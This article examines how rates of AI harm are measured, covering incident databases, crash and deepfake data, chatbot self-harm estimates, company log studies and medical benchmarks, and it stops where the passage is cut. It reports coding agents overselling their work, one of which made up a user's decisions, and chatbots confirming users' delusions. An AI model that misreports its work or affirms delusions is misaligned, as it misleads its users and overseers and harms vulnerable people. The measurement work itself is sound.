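Harm per output has fallen by 40 percent, harm per decision has risen by 20 percent, and harm per encounter has not changed. A vendor could lower harm per output just by having the software calculate extra risk scores that nobody reads.

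Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if electronic health records flagged them, which most don't yet do. But he adds that only a controlled comparison with unassisted care could show whether the AI caused the harm. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a group that fares worse. A single hospital would struggle to do this, because splitting 12 harmed patients among a dozen groups leaves about one in each.

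### What gets into an incident database

Incident databases are currently the most visible records of AI harm, and the two best known gather reports differently. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and found that 123 named contributors made 84 percent of the submissions. Most of these contributors send in articles about incidents that they happen to read.

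The other database belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and is largely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm plausibly could have occurred, or unrelated news. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it.

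In both databases, the amount of harm an entry represents varies. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage will probably become a separate event, so a death and the resulting lawsuit can become two entries. One entry can also cover thousands of people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

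Most AI harms never become an entry in a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between the two. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit its definition of an incident. If half the remaining cases dropped out at each stage, 1 in 64 would get through. If the share getting through one stage then rose from 50 to 75 percent, the number of entries would rise by half without any change in how often AI harmed people.

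Both organisations acknowledge this. The AI Incident Database tells users to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents," and the OECD says its monitor probably holds only a subset of all incidents. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, therefore tracks each theme's share of media coverage. A share is even further from a rate than a count is, because a harm can become more common while its share falls, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

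### Press reports against a fuller record of crashes

California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, so researchers can check how well press-based counts follow real events. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while companies reported 0 to 22 collisions a month to the state.

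The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also applied the same rules to both series to assign each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion." The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

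(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

where 1 would be perfect agreement.

After Cruise's suspension in October 2023, the company's collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the measure of risk in the database went up, because reporters were covering the suspension.

The test somewhat understates how well the database tracks crashes. Some of the database's incidents happened outside California, and some involved Teslas with a human driver supervising. Small counts also limit how high the correlation could be. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, monthly counts from a database that caught a random 8 percent of them would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the full record. The actual correlation is well below that, so press counts probably depend on press interest at least as much as on crashes.

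Abraham and colleagues also try the expert judgement they recommend, setting aside the Tesla cases and picking out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the researchers already knew the history, and nobody has tested whether an independent panel would choose the same dates. Abraham and colleagues also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incident counts mostly reflect changes in miles driven. Much of what a crash rate is supposed to measure is therefore assumed rather than measured. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

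### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfakes

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy denominator. A star is roughly a bookmark. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's value every 24 months, so that old tools gradually counted for less. They then fitted a statistical model to 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, using the star index to measure exposure and Google searches for "deepfake" to measure media attention.

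In the model, estimated risk moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. Raw counts did not rise sharply until 2023. The shift still appeared when the researchers varied several settings, though its date moved by some months.

The last part of the series is harder to interpret. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most ever, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average. The researchers attribute this to the growth in stars and leave open whether deepfakes became less harmful per use or the denominator grew faster than the incident count.

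Their calculation cannot settle the question. It defines adjusted risk as

log(actual incidents ÷ exposure) − log(expected incidents ÷ exposure) = log(actual incidents ÷ expected incidents)

Exposure cancels out, except for its effect on the expected number of incidents. That number also includes a trend over time, which gets steeper in this model. An average score therefore means that there were about as many incidents as the trend predicted, and the rate could still be very high.

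The index is also scaled to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can grow at most tenfold, however fast the tools really spread. Incidents rose about 66-fold, from 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 in 2025. Dividing by tenfold growth in exposure gives a rate more than six times as high, but if real exposure grew a hundredfold, the rate fell by about a third. GitHub stars can't be used to determine which is closer to the truth, because a programmer who stars a tool may never use it, and a fraudster may use a commercial service that isn't on GitHub.

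### Measuring change instead of level

Mengesha and colleagues ask less of the data, because the direction of change in harm per use can be easier to establish than the rate itself. If a source catches the same share c of all harms in both years, that share cancels:

(c × harms in year 2) ÷ (c × harms in year 1) = harms in year 2 ÷ harms in year 1

A source that misses 95 percent of cases can therefore still give the right trend if it misses 95 percent every year. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), McGregor, who contributed to both papers, told a US government workshop that the aim is to find out whether a technology is becoming safer "on a 'miles traveled basis.'"

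The analyst begins with a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. In the chatbot question, the population at risk is conversations between US users and chatbots, the exposure is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the harm is a chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

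The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. An authoritative record, such as official crash reports, ranks highest, followed by an estimate that combines several partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

The two trends together place the harm in one of four categories:

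| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Targeted measures |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue current strategy |

These labels don't show how much harm there is, and the total can grow even when the label is "mitigating."

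Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars and found that incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. They had federal crash reports (537 and 1,021) but had to estimate the miles (57 million and 187 million). For 2025, they scaled up Waymo's published mileage using the average of its 49 percent share of the industry's miles and its 68 percent share of crash reports. Using the crash-report share assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as other companies do. However, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the 49 percent share and about 7.5 using only the 68 percent share, both below the 2024 rate.

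The higher reporting threshold that took effect in June 2025 is a more serious problem. At the 2024 rate, there would have been about 1,760 reports in 2025, 740 more than were filed. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of earlier incidents too minor for a human driver to report, so the new threshold could account for much of that shortfall. The share of crashes that were reported probably fell during the year, and if so, it does not cancel out when the 2024 and 2025 rates are compared.

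### Four million conversations, then twelve million

Incident databases add little to what an analyst can learn about self-harm from public sources. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described whole platforms. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

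They therefore estimated the totals by multiplying three numbers for each month:

harmful conversations = US chatbot users × share in distress × share of replies that fall short

They estimated the number of American chatbot users by taking ChatGPT's weekly total, assuming that 18 percent were American, and dividing by OpenAI's share of web traffic to chatbots. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million people. By December 2025 the figure was 243 million. They based the share in distress on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They interpreted OpenAI's test results to mean that 60 percent of replies fell short until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

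| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55," but 3 ÷ 1.7 is about 1.8. The intended fraction is 1.7 ÷ 3, and correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.

The fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results. Both totals contain the same users and the same 0.15 percent, so these largely cancel in the division. Counting every month of 2025 equally and ignoring user numbers altogether gives

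(7 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.08) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.40

Because the number of users grew, the later, safer months count for more, which lowers the figure to 0.33. The public exposure data therefore add only a little to what one company reported about its own product.

Those test results also don't describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company chose test cases likely to produce bad replies, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." The error rates also include any reply that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines, which is a broader category than replies that encourage suicide or fail to discourage it. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If real failures were a tenth as common in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the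 trend would be the same.

The trend depends on whether ordinary conversations improved as much as the difficult ones. The drop from 60 to 8 percent is a reduction of 87 percent. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI found that the October model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. Applying their figure from August onwards would put the harmful share for 2025 at about 0.43. The improvement from 0.60 would then be about 30 percent instead of 44 percent.

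Holding the share of users in distress constant affects the estimated trend in exposure. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15 percent figure that OpenAI published in October 2025 to every month from January 2024, so their estimate of exposure tripled because the number of users tripled. If the share had been 0.25 percent in 2024, the estimate would show about 4 million harmful conversations in both years and no rise in total harm. It may be more likely that the share was below 0.15 percent in 2024. A survey that they cite found that twice as many American adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024, so people may also have become more willing to confide in chatbots.

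Using one company's figures for the whole industry is a smaller problem for the overall trend. ChatGPT's share of users fell to around 60 percent over the period. If the other 40 percent had seen no improvement, the harmful share for 2025 would be 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.60, or about 0.44, which is still below the starting 0.60. But an average can hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the high-profile suicides involved teenagers, many of whom use companion apps with characters designed to agree with them, and the estimate has no separate data on those apps.

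Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. Based on the researchers' inputs, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 by July 2025 and about 29,000 by December 2025. Total harm was "rising" from one year to the next, even though the weekly number ended close to its starting level. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

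To estimate their confidence, Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then draw many random combinations. Harm per conversation falls in about 82 percent of draws and rises in about 14 percent. Because the draws disagree about direction, their software then shifts some weight to "unclassifiable", giving a final result of 58.6 percent mitigating, 31.6 percent unclassifiable and 9.8 percent escalating. The decimals mean little because the researchers chose the factors by rough judgement.

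If OpenAI's tests are sound, it is reasonable to believe that chatbots handled these conversations better at the end of 2025 than in 2024. The estimate is much weaker evidence of how many people received a harmful reply.

### Harms the researchers would not classify

Mengesha and colleagues also tried three questions they could not answer, including whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms lead to more data breaches per attack. The exposure would be every attempted attack, including failed and unnoticed ones. Verizon, which collects breach data from many organisations, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall at large firms mainly reflects changes in who sent Verizon data. At least 87 percent of the recorded incidents at those firms were successful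 breaches, probably because firms deal with failed attacks privately.

They also looked at wrongful arrests after facial recognition software identified the wrong person. Lawsuits and news coverage reveal only a few cases a year. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody keeps a full inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. The best stand-in for exposure was the share of cities whose police use the technology, 54 of 268 in 2020. A department that runs one search a year counts the same in that figure as one that runs thousands.

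The remaining question was about investment scams that use deepfakes. Americans made about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that under 5 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Nobody knows how many scam attempts people saw. The researchers suspect attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting scams, but the researchers decline to classify the trend.

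Three of these researchers also worked on the paper by Abraham and colleagues, which assigned deepfake incidents to a phase based on GitHub stars. Declining to classify seems the better judgement. Criminals don't report their failed attempts, so searching public sources more diligently is unlikely to produce this denominator.

### Why the missing data stay missing

For hiring, medical AI and police searches, the obstacle has more to do with incentives. McGregor argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that when a company documents how its AI harmed people, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can demand in court. In 2018 he hoped that companies and governments would share their records, but he concedes that they largely have not. Governments find it easier to collect data on security flaws than on harms, because publishing data on harms increases the legal risks of powerful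 companies.

Current laws do little to change this. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws cover only a few leading developers and the most extreme events, and don't require public disclosure. The EU's AI Act covers more systems, but the authorities that receive reports aren't required to combine or publish them. Like the American order on driverless cars, these rules require companies to report incidents, not how much people use the system. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the relevant terms and begin to set up federal incident reporting, though McGregor expects a difficult fight over the details. For now, he advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make the products safer, but outsiders still couldn't calculate a rate.

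## What AI companies can count in their own logs

Chatbot companies record conversations on their own servers, so they can measure how much people use their products without relying on surveys or web traffic. They can also search those records for harm, usually by using an AI model to label each conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have published rates from their own records.

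A company can only count what it looks for, though. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

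### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, or of an unusually strong attachment to the chatbot:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people a week. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs.

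These figures measure exposure, meaning how many people in a vulnerable state used ChatGPT. Many of those people would have been suicidal even if they had never opened it. The figures don't measure how well ChatGPT answered them, so Mengesha and colleagues also needed a failure rate for their self-harm calculation.

OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm became 65 percent less common as it added safeguards and updated its model. This estimate appears to describe real conversations, so it is better evidence of improvement than scores on deliberately difficult test cases. But OpenAI has not published how common these replies were before or after the reduction. A fall from 20 to 7 percent and a fall from 0.2 to 0.07 percent are both reductions of 65 percent. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation a week, the first would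 leave 84,000 people a week with a poor reply and the second would leave 840.

A poor reply is also hard to define exactly. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to grade replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI has not updated the 0.15 percent figure in its later announcements. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million. If the 0.15 percent still held, it would now mean at least 1.35 million people a week, but OpenAI warned from the start that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and its users changed. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent, again without giving a starting level.

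### Risky conversations with Claude

Anthropic's study came closer to measuring what the chatbot does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for potential "disempowerment", which means that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

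A small AI model first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Risk | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
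| Distorted value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A conversation can be rated severe without anyone coming to harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that the risk had come true, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". A regretted message is very different from the injuries in a crash record, but such signs can be counted. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. They consider these figures a probable lower bound, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

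The risk varied by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one kind of risk, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. Software development made up about 40 percent of all conversations, and less than 1 percent of those had such a rating. The overall average therefore depends on the mix of topics, much as a crash rate depends on the mix of roads, and a company could lower it just by attracting more programmers.

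### The trend comes from a different set of conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to track the risk over time. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

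The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it. A change in which conversations people rate might explain it. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky, the share is 5 percent. If a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, people may submit only 500 ratings, and the same 50 conversations become 10 percent. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the increase to any one cause. It is reasonable to conclude that risky conversations became more common among rated ones, but not that they became more common in all of Claude's traffic.

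A company can't rely on complaints, because users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief also rated those conversations favourably. Ratings fell below average only where users showed signs of acting or judging against their own values.

### When most of the alarms are false

Rare events are hard to count even with complete records. Suppose that 1 in 6,000 conversations really is a severe case, and that a classifier (a model that sorts conversations into categories) catches every one of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. Among 1.5 million conversations there would be

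- 1,500,000 ÷ 6,000 = 250 real cases
- 1,500,000 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1,500 false alarms

The classifier correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless conversations, but only 14 percent of the 1,750 conversations it flags are harmful. A company that counted every flag as harmful would report a rate of about 1 in 860 conversations. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its October figures and compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

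The false-alarm rate in this example is invented, and Anthropic's must have been much lower for distorted actions. Its classifier flagged only about 1 in 6,000 conversations as severe, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. But a false-alarm rate that sounds tiny could still account for much of the result. The correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

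Sharma and colleagues report that their first filter kept almost 90 percent of conversations with any moderate or severe rating. If the whole process caught 90 percent of severe cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 1 in 5,400. With one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, it would be about 1 in 13,500.

Confusion between neighbouring grades is probably a bigger problem than false alarms about harmless conversations. More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one grade of a human's, but the scale has only four grades, and this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". The classifier rated about 13,300 conversations, or 1 in 113, as moderate for distorted actions. If it had mistakenly rated another 133 moderate conversations as severe, equal to just 1 percent of that number, they would make up more than half of the 250 severe cases. The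 researchers caution against reading their results as precise estimates.

By the rule of three, showing that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 60,000 harmless conversations would require people to check 180,000 of them without finding one false alarm. Reading the 250 flagged conversations would be much quicker and would show directly how many were real cases. To estimate how many cases the classifier missed, someone would also have to read a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

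False alarms can also hide a trend. In the invented example, if real cases doubled from 250 to 500, flags would rise only 14 percent, from 1,750 to 2,000. If the company instead halved false alarms by improving its classifier, flags would drop to 1,000 with no change in the number of real cases. A company that changes its classifier therefore needs to run the old and new versions on the same conversations before it reports a trend.

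### Coding agents that overstate their success

Outsiders can do this kind of counting when users share their records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research group Transluce, used AI judges to read sessions in which people worked with coding agents, systems that write and run software for a user. The judges looked for "overselling", where an agent gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions kept returning blank answers, and the agent made up the user's decisions and recorded them as settled.

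| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Severe cases were about 18 times as common in the public collection. The two groups of sessions may differ in the models, the tasks and the instructions people gave, so the gap doesn't show that Transluce found a better way to use the same agents. Neither percentage is a general overselling rate for coding agents. A company that published only its own staff's experience could give a very favourable picture of what its customers see.

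The severe figures are somewhat less prone to false alarms than a single classifier's would be, because a second AI model generated arguments against each severe finding and could overturn it. If such a check removed 90 percent of false alarms and kept 90 percent of real cases, the 1,750 flags in the earlier example would shrink to 375, of which 225 would be real. That calculation assumes the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

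### Sessions, messages, people and tasks

A session with a coding agent can contain a great deal of work. *SWE-chat*, the paper that introduced the public collection, describes 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or opening a file. If 1.8 percent of all those sessions contained exactly one severe case each, there would be 108 cases:

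| Unit of exposure | Number | Severe overselling per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 6,000 | 18 |
| User prompt | 63,000 | 1.7 |
| Tool call | 355,000 | 0.3 |

As agents take on longer jobs, the rate per session could rise while the rate per tool call falls. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job would probably care most about the rate per task. A task that takes five sessions, each with a 1.8 percent chance of severe overselling, has about a 9 percent chance of at least one case if the sessions are independent. To calculate the rate per task from real logs, a company would need to know which sessions belong to the same task.

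With chatbots, the important distinction is between the rate per conversation and the rate per person. If everyone faced the same severe risk of distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, someone who has 520 conversations a year would have a 33 percent chance of at least one severe case that year. If most of the severe cases came from a few heavy users, the great majority of people would never have one. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so their results can't show which is closer to the truth.

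OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, 0.15 percent. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15 percent if the same people showed signs every week, but 7.8 percent (52 × 0.15) if they were different people every week. OpenAI could narrow that range by checking how often the same accounts reappear.

### Nobody keeps logs of friends

None of these rates comes with a human baseline. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the subject was most often what someone else was thinking or feeling. Friends do this too, and a friend who hears one side of a quarrel may readily agree that the absent partner is a narcissist.

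If friends gave a comparably bad answer in 1 in 100 such conversations, and Claude in 1 in 1,300, Claude's rate would be about 0.08 times theirs. If therapists did so in 1 in 10,000, Claude's rate would be 7.7 times theirs. Both human figures are invented, and a fair comparison would also need to match the topics, since much of Claude's traffic is about software. Claude could be far safer than one kind of adviser and far more dangerous than another, and Anthropic can't determine either from its logs.

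The figures on coding agents have the same gap. Human programmers may also tell colleagues that the tests pass without having run them. An employer could apply Transluce's definition to its programmers' messages and test records, though the programmers might be reluctant to take part.

### Why companies are cautious

Privacy is the most serious reason for caution, because checking a classifier properly requires people to read some of the conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. Anthropic's researchers worked mainly from automated summaries and say they viewed no user data without permission. That protects users but makes it harder to check the severe cases by hand. Measuring long-term trends would also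 require keeping conversations, or at least their labels, for longer.

Tracking risk across conversations raises a similar problem. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps these notes only for a limited time. Such notes could help a company count people instead of conversations, but they also record which users seemed suicidal.

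Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding totals. As long as the groups are large, nobody can learn anything about a single user from the number of conversations on a service or the share that a classifier flagged. Companies may also worry that detailed usage figures would show competitors where their business is growing. A breakdown by customer or country plausibly would, but OpenAI already announces its weekly users, and Anthropic has published the share of its conversations on each broad topic.

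Lawsuits give companies another reason to hold back, as McGregor argues. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. A company that searches its logs thoroughly could also look worse than one that hardly searches.

### What the law asks for

Governments could require companies to publish usage figures, but the main AI laws focus on serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health, and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can consider how many registered users a model has when deciding whether these rules apply to it. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish how many conversations people have with their models,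 or to include that number in an incident report.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and policing, would create better records. The systems must log events automatically, and those that identify people remotely by their faces must also record when each use begins and ends. These logs could supply the count of police searches that is missing in the United States, although the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including logging, to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

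California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify, and neither law requires developers to report the number of conversations.

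Another California law, SB 243, comes closer. As signed in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state will publish the data. But operators don't have to report the number of users or conversations, so the published counts will have no denominator.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Companies that moderate content automatically must also publish indicators of how accurate their systems are. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to publish the number of conversations, the number flagged for each defined harm, and the results of an independent check on a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. The check on unflagged conversations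 would matter most, because without it a company could lower its published rate by using a classifier that misses more cases.

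## The view that AI should be compared with human work task by task

Company logs lack a human baseline, but researchers can create one. They can give the same cases to an AI system and to people, or choose at random who gets AI help, and then count the bad results in each group. If the AI and the people each handle the same n cases, with a harmful results for the AI and h for the people, then

rate ratio = (a ÷ n) ÷ (h ÷ n) = a ÷ h

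When an AI and humans do the same tasks, their exposure is the same, so nobody needs to know how many medical conversations take place in a country. Both also face equally hard cases, which avoids the problem of comparing highway miles with city miles. Somebody checks every answer, so the count doesn't depend on a journalist or an unhappy customer noticing the harm.

The comparison also suits the decisions people have to make. A hospital considering a new tool wants to know whether its own patients would do better with it, and it would learn very little about that from a national rate of harm from medical AI. On this view, Santoro's question of whether to count outputs, decisions or patient encounters does not need to be settled, because the unit is a case.

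### How often doctors get it wrong

Medicine is a good test of this approach because researchers have studied human error in it more than in most other fields. Even so, the error rate depends heavily on the cases and on what counts as an error. The essay *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* puts the diagnostic error rate in primary care at 10 to 15 percent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians working without AI gave wrong answers 29 percent of the time.

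A study in Kenya implies a higher figure still. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had independent doctors review notes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. An AI tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent, or one error for every 18.1 visits. From those two numbers we can work out the error rate without the tool:

(1 ÷ 18.1) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 35 percent of visits

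The same calculation gives about 55 percent for treatment errors. Yet only 4.3 percent of the patients whose clinicians lacked the tool said in follow-up calls that they weren't feeling better. Many patients recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, and reviewers may count omissions that made no difference as errors.

Comparing an AI error rate from one study with a human error rate from another could lead to almost any conclusion. Having the same graders assess the AI and humans on the same cases largely solves this, even if the graders are too strict.

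### A hundred consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists. The version they released in July 2026 has 100 cases across 10 specialties, each rewritten so that nobody could identify the patient. Each case also has 10 variants, which change details that should not affect the advice.

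For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

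An AI grader then checks which actions each answer contains. Such graders can be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' scores for the same answers agreed barely better than chance. But the NOHARM grader has the easier task of matching an answer to a list. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians.

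The main results cover 20 general or medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical literature before answering:

| Answer | Cases with potential for severe harm | Ratio to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | 2.9% | 0.08 |
| Worst system | 24.6% | 0.66 |
| Do nothing | 37% | 1.00 |

AMBOSS, which makes LiSA, reports in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that LiSA was the best system. Doximity also advertises the results of its rival tool, which beat general models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four, so their ranking gives a buyer little reason to choose one over another.

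Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. The grader often marks an action as missing when an answer implies it without stating it, and many of the missing actions concern counselling or follow-up. An experienced doctor might arrange a follow-up appointment without being told to, but a patient reading the same answer might not know one was needed. The 24.6 percent therefore does not mean that one patient in four would come to harm, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as real-world event rates.

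The "do nothing" figure is also a somewhat artificial baseline. Doing nothing omits every recommended action, so it fails severely whenever all three physicians thought that omitting some action could cause severe harm. But these patients already had a doctor, who was worried enough to write to a specialist, so it would hardly reassure them that the worst system beat inaction by a third.

### Doctors on the same cases

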